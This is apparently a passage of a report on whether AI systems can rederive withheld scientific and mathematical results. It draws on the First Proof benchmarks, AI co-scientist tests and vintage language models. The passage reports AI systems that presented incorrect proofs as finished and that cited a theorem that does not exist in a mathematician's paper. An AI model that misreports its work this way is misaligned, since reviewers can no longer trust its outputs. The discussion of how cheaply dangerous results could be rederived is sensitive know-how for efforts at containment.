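A result's classification can change as the public record grows. It doesn't depend on how much computation the derivation takes, so a result can count as reachable by reasoning even if no existing computer could finish deriving it.

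### How many experiments does a perfect reasoner need?

Suppose a result is one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidates, and public evidence rules out all but 2¹⁰ (1,024). A perfect reasoner could narrow the candidates to those 1,024 from the public evidence alone, but would need new data to narrow them further.

Narrowing the 1,024 candidates to the right one takes experiments. If each experiment gives a yes or a no, *k* experiments can produce at most 2ᵏ different patterns of answers. Each candidate needs a different pattern, and nine experiments give only 512, so *k* must be at least ten. Someone might guess the right candidate sooner, but would have no way of knowing that the guess was right.

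Reasoning still helps in choosing experiments. Someone who tests the candidates one at a time needs about 512 tests on average. A better plan is to number the candidates in binary and have each experiment reveal one digit of the right candidate's number. Ten experiments are then enough, and a laboratory could run them all at once. Such experiments aren't always possible, but where they are, good reasoning cuts the number needed by a factor of about fifty.

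The need for data can also be a weaker protection than it seems if you count ten yes-or-no experiments. A measurement that distinguishes 32 outcomes can give as much information as five of those experiments, so two such measurements could be enough. And if any of 32 among the 1,024 candidates would serve the rederiver's purpose, testing candidates one at a time will find a usable one after about 31 tries on average.

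### When two theories fit the same facts

The available evidence may not settle what to believe, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The correlation alone can't establish whether the games make children aggressive, aggressive children like the games, or something else, such as being bullied, causes both.

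Probability theory shows why more thought doesn't help. For two hypotheses *A* and *B* and evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(*A*|*E*) / *P*(*B*|*E*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] × [*P*(*E*|*A*) / *P*(*E*|*B*)]

The last factor compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. If both predicted it equally well, that factor is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. A reasoner can still favor the simpler hypothesis, and often should, but only a new observation can show whether that choice was right.

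The physician William Farr found that death rates in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell with height above the Thames. He thought bad air collected in low ground, but low ground was also closer to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak, but could not have derived the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded such a variable.

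New data seems to have been necessary for knowing the cause of cholera, but not for guessing it. The London doctor John Snow had already proposed in 1849 that cholera spread through water. In 1854, he compared neighboring houses that got their water from different companies, but he had to go door to door to collect the missing data on which company served which house. If someone had already published the companies' customer lists alongside the addresses of the dead, the same question could have been answered by reasoning from existing data.

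When the evidence fits several theories, not knowing which is correct protects a secret only if those theories disagree about something the AI needs to know. Around 1905, Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and that objects moving through it shrink. Albert Einstein's special relativity did not need the ether. As Djajadikerta recounts, the two theories at first explained the known experiments about equally well. An engineer who only wanted to predict the results of those experiments could have used either theory.

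### From theorems to medicines

Most results fall somewhere between pure mathematics and the trout in the lake.

| Result | What reasoning can settle | What may need new data |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Everything | Nothing |
| An algorithm | That it gives the right answer, and how its running time grows | Its exact speed on a particular machine |
| A lens designed from the laws of optics | Its shape and where it should focus | Whether the available glass is good enough |
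| The hardness of a new material | A prediction as good as the best simulation | The true value, where simulations are unreliable |
| The effect of a food or drug on a disease | A list of plausible effects | Whether the effect occurs, in whom and at what dose |

Results that once needed new data can become reachable by reasoning. Known physical laws determine most properties of a material in principle, but exact calculations usually take too much computing power, so scientists approximate or measure. When an approximation becomes accurate enough, anyone with a computer can calculate a property that scientists previously had to measure.

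Published data can make it possible to compute results that once required new measurements. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the folded shapes of proteins, learned from large databases of structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Biologists can now often compute a new protein's shape instead of measuring it. No single publication revealed those shapes, so anyone trying to keep one protein's structure secret would have had to worry about thousands of papers on other proteins.

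Predictions like these tend to be most reliable close to what people have already measured. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new materials in 2023, but Djajadikerta notes that the vast majority substituted elements within known types of crystal structure, such as swapping one element for its neighbor in the periodic table.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

A result can also go unnoticed for years because its two halves were published separately and nobody has read both. The information scientist Don Swanson named this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil in the diet changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar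 changes might relieve Raynaud's. For instance, fish oil can make blood less viscous, and doctors had reported unusually viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. No citations linked the two groups, but together they implied that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had proposed in print.

Doctors at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may help people with Raynaud's tolerate cold, as reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989). The public record had been enough to produce this hypothesis, but testing it required new data from patients. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) say that the point of joining two literatures is to draw attention to a connection that may be worth investigating, not to prove it.

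By then Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples. In one, they used eleven indirect connections to suggest that a lack of magnesium plays a part in migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported results that fit. But, like the lists of multiples, these examples don't give a success rate. Swanson and Smalheiser point out that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the literature. Ten thousand specialist topics, for example, form almost 50 million pairs.

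*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a later test in which a program ranked the implied links for each disease by how many intermediate topics they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. Someone with only that ranking would have had about a thousand other ideas to test before fish oil. Swanson had used expert judgment rather than a ranking like this to pick out the connection, so the ranks mostly reflect the limits of a simple count. A better reasoner should be able to rank the good ideas higher, which in this case would have avoided a great many clinical trials, but fish oil itself would still have needed one.

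In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of such mixed cases for language models. They start from a distinction in earlier work between systematic facts, which follow from rules (2.345754 is less than 8.754), and arbitrary facts, which one has to look up (the year *The Shining* came out). They argue that scientific discoveries fit neither category well, and come instead from a "frontier" of statements that the training data make more plausible but do not settle.

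If a model's frontier statements are true with average probability γ, it should produce γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. At γ = 0.5, that is one discovery per falsehood. At γ = 0.01, it is one discovery per 99 falsehoods, and someone has to test the statements to find it. Ninety-nine failed tests take little time if each one only requires running a program, but if each takes months in a laboratory, the failures may be enough to keep the result secret for years.

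### Could a falling apple reveal general relativity?

People disagree about how much a very good reasoner could learn from very little data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that makes perfect use of evidence and watches the world through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would invent general relativity (Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time) "as a hypothesis," though perhaps not the leading one.

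Yudkowsky accepts the limit in the worked example above. He writes that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he argues that humans come nowhere near this limit. In the story that makes up most of his essay, flickering stars send Earth a picture of about four million bits, and a civilization full of Einsteins uses it to work out much of the physics of another universe. But even this civilization is left with two rival theories after years of analysis. It can rule one out only when a second picture arrives ten years later, and a third picture forces a major change to the other.

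The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the apple video lacks the necessary evidence because it shows that things fall, but not that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them roughly a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, he needed heavy balls and a purpose-built balance shielded from drafts.

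titotal adds that simpler theories explain the video better. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view. To illustrate the problem, titotal shows the reader a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

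The evidence for choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's is weaker still. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the apple's fall by roughly one part in a billion. An apple that starts from rest drops about two centimeters in three frames of ordinary video, so the two theories' predictions of its position differ by less than the width of an atom. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is therefore almost exactly 1, which means the video barely changes the odds between the theories.

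A reader commenting on titotal's essay argued that if the video can't distinguish the theories, it doesn't favor Newton's either, so the ranking depends on which theory is simpler. The reader added that Einstein's equation is short for someone who finds curved geometry as natural as flat. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is easier to compute with, and the reader replied that a law can be simple to state but hard to compute with. titotal then allowed that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but not for someone with only three pictures.

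Another commenter argued that the laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, while a photograph contains megabytes. But most of those megabytes are redundant or have nothing to do with gravity, and Yudkowsky himself says that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A full hypothesis would also have to account for the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more description than the laws do.

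General relativity might well be on the superintelligence's list of hypotheses, as Yudkowsky literally claims, but three frames of a falling apple could not show that it was true. That matters less for containment than it may seem to, because a real AI system will have far more than three frames to go on, as titotal agrees. General relativity is data-bound for someone who has seen only the apple, but it was close to derivation-bound for a physicist in 1915 who knew the published physics. Einstein completed the theory by reasoning, and it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

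In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines a slower civilization that reaches general relativity only after many extra experiments, and then insists that nobody could have found it from Mercury's orbit alone. Guardians could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a result requires new data because a secret program needed years of experiments to reach it. A better reasoner might have reached it from what was already in print.

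### Can a language model invent a new principle?

Even if the public record fixes a result, an AI system may be unable to make the derivation. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models lack a particular kind of reasoning, and also uses general relativity as the test case. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sorts reasoning into three kinds:

- **Induction** finds a general rule in many observations.
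- **Deduction** works out what follows from given premises.
- **Abduction** invents a new explanation for something surprising.

On this account, induction can't explain Einstein's discovery, because Newton's theory had almost no known failures to learn from. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet. Deduction can't explain the discovery either, because Einstein first needed new premises. He got the crucial one by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluding that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy calls this step a "jump" and says language models are "structurally incapable" of it, because they learn from text and cannot simulate physical experience.

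Zahavy concedes that a model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity from them. It might even avoid Einstein's worst mistake. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to finish the theory. Zahavy's concession makes containment harder to defend, because the premise that gravity and acceleration are locally the same fits in one sentence. A person could supply it, or it could leak, and an AI system could then do the work that took Einstein years.

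AI results since January 2026 count against the broader idea that models can only rearrange what they have read. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that, while they were working, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and to a construction in which the standard equations of fluid flow break down in a finite time. Finding a counterexample requires inventing a new object and then checking that it works, which looks much like abduction followed by deduction.

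These results don't refute Zahavy's narrower claim, however. The axioms of mathematics stayed the same, and nobody had to propose a new principle about nature. Zahavy also says that his proposed remedy, giving models a simulated physical world to experiment in, is meant for the physical sciences.

Physics offers less evidence. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI contributions to the first two, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put only a question mark under new frameworks. That isn't strong evidence that AI can't produce one, because humans have produced only a handful in centuries. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests testing this more directly by giving an AI all the scientific data available up to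 1905 and seeing whether it finds special relativity. It raises an objection to current models similar to Zahavy's, that they recombine existing concepts, whereas Einstein had to abandon some.

Even if Zahavy is right, that would protect few dangerous results from being rederived. A design or a method of attack is usually a new use of known laws, so rederiving it doesn't require replacing current physics. It belongs with the new solutions in Shalyt and colleagues' scheme, the category where AI has already had the most success.

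## How well does AI recover unpublished mathematics?

Mathematics is the simplest field for testing whether AI systems can rederive withheld results, because theorems can be derived by reasoning alone and mathematicians often have unpublished proofs. In 2026, a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a project that gives AI systems questions whose answers only a few people know. The organizers mainly want to find out how well AI can do mathematical research, but their method also directly tests rederivation.

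### Ten encrypted answers

On February 6, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research, and posted the answers online in encrypted form. They released the solutions about a week later. Each proof took roughly five pages or less, and none had appeared in public, including online or in talks. Many of the questions were small steps in larger projects. The AI systems could search the internet, as could a system trying to rederive a withheld result outside a test. The organizers gave the best public models one attempt at many of the questions, and the models struggled with a lot of them.

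OpenAI did better with an unreleased model that it was still training. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the company's ten attempts are very likely correct. OpenAI had thought a sixth was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary. The model solved two of the problems over the first weekend and at least three more as its training continued.

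It's hard to tell how much of this the model did alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Other entrants may have helped their systems more. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules forbade mathematical help from humans.

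### Thirty referees and four systems

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organizers ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem, and three *harnesses*, programs that call AI models many times and combine or check the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. A solution passed if it was correct or had only errors that an expert could readily fix.

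| System | Problems passed | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed six by itself and might have passed a seventh, but a technical fault left it without a solution to Problem 6. Technical faults also disrupted Momus. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $23 per passing solution. ProofCouncil, which mostly calls the same model, solved more problems but cost about $530 per passing solution.

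One of the seven passes wasn't really a rederivation. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians had withheld a proof for all probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, which they found by noticing a link to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find the link and proved the inequality for other probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The referees judged this correct and new, but it was not the withheld result. On the other six problems, a system reached what the mathematicians had withheld, or something equivalent.

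However, the organizers had deliberately chosen problems that were hard for AI. They dropped two candidates because the answers followed quickly from published work. Before the test, several standard models with a 30-minute limit had failed on all ten remaining problems. The systems would therefore probably have recovered a larger share of ordinary unpublished results.

A rederiver would also have had to work out which solutions to trust. Of the 39 that the systems submitted, 22 failed. The systems described some of these as incomplete but presented others as finished proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at Problem 5 misapplied a published theorem at the crucial step, an error that the organizers thought a non-expert would find hard to spot.

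### Which results were hard to recover?

In the second batch, the time a result took to discover would have given anyone guarding it a poor indication of whether AI could recover it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Problem 4 took the geometer Larry Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and none of the four systems made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported solution cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that would have settled the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

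The systems tended to do best when a similar result was already in print. Richard Schwartz based Problem 2 on a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years. He proved the conjecture after about four years of intermittent work and published the proof in 2025. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that paper could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and some copied his labels without citing him. His paper was a *prerequisite*, a published finding without which the withheld result would have been much harder to reach.

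But a similar published proof wasn't always enough. Problem 10 also called for translating a published argument into a different mathematical setting, and no system managed it. The problem's authors had warned that the translation was difficult and estimated that a strong graduate student in the subfield would need two or three weeks.

The systems did not always need to follow the mathematicians' approach. On Problem 5, which had taken the mathematicians four to five weeks, ProofCouncil found a different proof that established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Hiding every idea in the original proof would not have prevented ProofCouncil from finding this one.

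### Nine out of ten by October

The third batch used new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in early October and published the results on October 14. ProofCouncil, now using OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. At least one other system solved the problem that ProofCouncil missed.

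GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per correct solution, compared with $23 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four months earlier. The two batches had different problems and slightly different grading, so this is only an approximate measure of progress. But the problems in the third batch could have longer proofs, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from easier questions.

The other systems did much worse. *MerLean*, another harness built on OpenAI's models, solved four problems, and Anthropic's *Siege* solved three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege submitted nothing for five problems. This batch penalized wrong answers, so declining to answer could be sensible, and Siege's score may understate what its model could have found.

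The open-weight entrant solved none of the problems. It ran on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and cost about $2,000. The reviewers found it generally less capable than the best publicly available model of December 2025, which suggests a lag of more than nine months. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had measured a lag of only about four months on general AI benchmarks.

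If the longer lag is typical of hard derivations, guardians have some time between when a few companies' models can recover a result and when anyone can download a model that can. A single entrant can't establish that the lag is typical, because a better harness might have got more out of the same model. ProofCouncil's results show how much a harness can add, at least to a strong model.

The scores also leave out the most capable systems, because First Proof tests only models that the public can use. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the organizers turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models. If one of those models could recover a result that no public model could, First Proof would not have detected it.

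### Four thousand open problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Forty-two percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

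None of this was strictly rederivation, because nobody was known to have the answers. That helps explain why the model made progress on only about 9 percent of the problems, while the best system in First Proof's third batch solved 90 percent. First Proof's problems had short solutions that human experts had already found. Experts have tried and failed to solve many open problems, and some may have no short solution. A withheld result is more like a First Proof problem in that somebody has already reached it, though a secret program might have used a much longer derivation than First Proof allows.

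The release is better evidence of how little it costs to try a long list of questions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly would cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, the model made about 11 attempts per result, which raises the cost per result to roughly $1,100 to $11,000. A company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford many results at that price.

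Such low costs raise the rate at which a group takes up a question (*a* in the formula *r* = *aq*), but only for questions on the group's list. OpenAI's list consisted of problems that mathematicians had already written down, and a secret result may answer a question that isn't on any such list.

### When rival laboratories find the same thing

If one AI company found a dangerous result and kept it secret, its competitors might soon find it too. Two cases from 2026 offer evidence about how soon, but they differ greatly in what the second company already knew.

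OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced on August 1 that the company's AI had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. According to a report later that month, Anthropic's Fable model reproduced five of the ten within a day. The announcement was itself a very strong hint, since it identified ten problems on which AI could succeed, and OpenAI published its proofs and accounts of the model's reasoning with it. Unless whoever ran Fable withheld all of this from the model, the reproduction doesn't establish that Fable could have found the five results independently. At most, it suggests that a rival's model can often reproduce results quickly once people know which problems to give it.

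The October case is much better evidence of independent discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, so OpenAI's announcement can't have been a hint.

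Anthropic may still have had a weaker hint. The manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6 included surprisingly fast algorithms for other old problems, such as multiplying whole numbers (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Anyone who saw them had reason to think that other famous beliefs about the limits of computation might be wrong, and that it was a good time to use AI to investigate them.

If Anthropic's model found the algorithm first and Anthropic had tried to keep it secret, the secret would have lasted ten days at most. If OpenAI's model was first, we can't tell from the dates how long it alone had the result, because OpenAI could have had it for some time before releasing it. Either way, neither company could have relied for long on the other not having it.

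This is what one would expect if companies' models reach similar levels of ability at about the same time and are given the same famous problems. It makes it hard to predict how much longer a result will stay secret from how long it already has. A result may stay hidden for decades while no AI can find it, and then several companies may find it in the same month. But the hypothesis was one of the best-known conjectures in computer science, so both companies had an obvious reason to test it. They might not have such a reason for an obscure result.

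### How much does the question give away?

First Proof's organizers give each system a precisely stated question and its definitions. Formulating such a question is a large part of the work. Abouzaid and colleagues say their test covers only the final and best-specified stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and developed the framework for answering it. Like the Nth Country Experiment, First Proof therefore measures *q*, a group's chance of success, but not *a*.

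Being given the exact answer seems to have mattered less than being given a clear question. In the second batch, the systems passed two of the four problems that asked them to prove a particular statement, three of the four that asked only whether something was true, and both of the open-ended ones, though one of those passes was for ProofCouncil's different solution to Problem 3. Ten problems are too few to show that knowing the answer doesn't help, especially since some were much harder than others.

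A smaller case suggests that knowing a result's statement can help an AI system a great deal. In early 2026, a mathematician working on a geometry problem found a useful lower bound without using AI. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra didn't come up with this bound when asked for lower bounds in specific cases, but could prove it once given the statement. The mathematician also says that the bound was essential for working out what the paper's main theorem should be. GPT-6 Astra then supplied a crucial part of that theorem's proof. Someone guarding a result like this would have to hide the statement as well as the proof, because an AI system could work out the proof from the statement.

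Hints about method can also save time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Pharos, a harness that used GPT-6 Astra to find a new algebraic proof in geometry. Pharos took 19 hours and 57 minutes without human help, and 11 hours and 38 minutes when experts gave it hints at the start. That is 42 percent less time, though it compares only two runs. The harness seems to have mattered more than the hints, because mathematicians had already tried GPT-6 Astra Pro through its ordinary web interface and got no solution, even after many rounds of guidance. In its unaided run, Pharos established 273 intermediate facts and used only four in the final proof, a amount of unused work that would discourage a person but only increases the computing bill for an AI system.

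How far these findings apply to dangerous results depends largely on how those results can be checked. A proof needs no experiment, and if it is written in Lean, a computer can check it without an expert. An attack on software is similarly easy to check if a person can test it on their own machine. In either case, an AI system could generate hundreds of candidates, automatically discard the failures and keep the one that works. Candidates for a new material or drug would still need laboratory tests.

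The other limit is that someone has to pose the question. AI systems may learn to produce their own lists of promising questions and work through them, but nobody knows how close they are. In June 2026, the First Proof organizers wrote that they had no concrete proposals for an experiment to measure whether AI can come up with interesting new conjectures.

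## How well does AI recover findings in the empirical sciences?

The referees in First Proof could check a recovered theorem by reading its proof, but checking a claim about bacteria or galaxies requires examining them. Most tests of AI in the empirical sciences skip that step and measure only how often a system proposes what scientists later found.

### Guessing a paper from its references

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could recover a research paper's main idea from the earlier papers it cites. The test used 643 papers, most of them from 2026. Some were presented as talks at a machine learning conference, and the rest were articles from Nature journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials science, medicine and physics.

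For each paper, a model received the titles and abstracts of the references published before that paper. The model saw neither the paper nor the question it answered. It proposed five different hypotheses, and other models judged whether each one matched the paper's title and abstract.

The seven models' match rates ranged from 3.4 to 15.0 percent, depending on the model and the field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, 13.3 percent. All seven did worst on the machine learning papers.

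Chen and colleagues then combined the four strongest models. Each model proposed five hypotheses, criticized the others' hypotheses, and could then revise its own. A tournament picked five of the 20. This pipeline averaged 36.0 percent across the six fields. Some of the gain may come from having more candidates. The pipeline's hypotheses were also about twice as long as the single models', which gave the judges more text in which to find a match.

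These rates are per hypothesis, but someone trying to recover a result needs only one of the five hypotheses to be right. On that measure, the pipeline was hardly better than a single model. The figures below pool all the papers, so they differ slightly from the averages across fields.

| | Best single model in each field | Four-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that matched | 14.6% | 35.6% |
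| Papers with at least one match | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The pipeline's matches were concentrated on some of the papers. If they had been spread at random, roughly 80 percent of the papers would have had at least one, allowing for the rule that no model judged its own hypotheses. The pipeline mostly produced more versions of the right idea for papers where a single model would have found it anyway. The 55 percent figure is more worrying for someone guarding a result, and reaching it takes only one model and one request.

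Recall from training data can't easily explain these results. Of the 643 papers, 236 first became public after March 22, 2026, the latest estimated training cutoff of any of the models. The pipeline still averaged 31.1 percent on those papers, and the best single model averaged 12.4 percent. Rates were somewhat higher on older papers, which may reflect some memorization, but the two groups also differ in their mix of fields.

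It is less clear that the judging is reliable. Chen and colleagues have not yet reported whether human experts agree with the AI judges, and the judges often disagreed with each other about the pipeline's hypotheses. Claude and GPT accepted more of them than the two Chinese models on the panel. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. AI judges gave most hypotheses similar, moderately high ratings, and they strongly favored the AI-generated ones for novelty. Judging novelty is a different task from judging a match, but AI judges could be too generous at both.

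The reference lists also helped the models a great deal. Scientists choose their references already knowing what their paper will say, so the list shows which areas of research to combine. A list that covers ten topics leaves only 45 pairs to consider, compared with the tens of millions that make unnoticed connections like Swanson's hard to find. Someone trying to recover a secret result would have to find the relevant papers without such a list.

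In other ways the test was harder than real rederivation would be. The models could not search the web or read the full text of the references, and each single model got only one attempt at writing its five hypotheses. A reference list is also a much vaguer prompt than the exact questions in First Proof.

### A withheld finding about bacteria

In the best-known case of AI recovering an unpublished laboratory finding, Google's Co-Scientist had an exact question to work from. Co-Scientist uses several agents built on Google's Gemini model. Some propose hypotheses, others criticize them and compare them in a tournament, and another revises the strongest ones.

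José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, of Imperial College London, spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Their experiments showed that these pieces use tails from various viruses that infect bacteria. A virus's tail is the part that injects DNA into a cell. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* reports that the team withheld the finding because of a pending patent.

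Google offered the team a chance to test the system. Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they asked it a question they had already answered in the laboratory, because the answer to a new one might take years to check. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was the mechanism they had found. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) count this as an independent recovery of a then unpublished finding.

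How independently the system recovered the finding depends on what it had to work with. Horizons lists the research question and the introduction and references from the team's paper. Levey adds web search, databases and private documents that people had submitted by hand. An introduction or reference list written by people who know the answer can point toward it, even if they are careful to leave it out.

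Critics also pointed out that the system had a 2023 paper by the same team on how these pieces of DNA steal virus tails. Penadés agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and said the system's contribution was to put them together.

This is a good argument against the claim that Co-Scientist produced a wholly original idea, but it should not much reassure someone guarding a secret. The team had itself published the prerequisite 2023 paper, so any person or AI system trying to rederive the result could have used it. By Penadés's account, the hypothesis was an example of what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge.

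In 2023, the researchers thought that the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside cells. The critics suggest that Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it missed this supposed restriction. If so, the experts' mistaken belief was part of what made the result hard to find, and it gave no protection against a system that ignored it.

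One success doesn't show how often such a system would succeed. If Co-Scientist could answer only half of such questions, it would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single trial. The test dates from early 2025, and Gottweis, Weng and colleagues expect the design to work better with newer models.

Access to the system has also widened. Maria Liakata, a language-processing researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was more of a showcase than a detailed technical account, and that other scientists would have to work with Google to replicate it. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced a version for individual researchers, with automatic checks meant to flag unethical research goals. More people can now ask the system questions like the Imperial team's, including questions whose answers somebody else is keeping secret.

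### Models that have read only old books

The tail finding did not revolutionize biology, and most of the ideas in Reconstruction came from ordinary research papers. It is harder to test whether AI can also recover discoveries that changed a whole science, because modern models were trained on accounts of all the famous ones. Asking them to rediscover relativity, for example, mostly tests their memory.

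One solution is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training one on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have built such "vintage" models with different cutoff dates.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that include a model's weights), on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, reports that Hla asked it to explain observations that later led to modern physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Machina Mirabilis once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses,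 which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its other answers failed. They often imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. This is close to the premise that Zahavy thinks a language model could never invent, but Machina Mirabilis couldn't use it. That failure doesn't test Zahavy's claim about invention, because the model also failed at the derivation, which Zahavy considers easier.

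The largest vintage model announced by April 2026 was talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. In one test, they measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

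They also tested whether vintage models could learn to program, though no digital computer existed in 1930. The models saw a few sample Python programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They solved a small share of the problems, and every correct answer was either a single line or a slight change to one of the samples. For example, after seeing a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of how to undo an operation, but it is much easier than rederiving the results of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which Levine and colleagues suggest as a future test.

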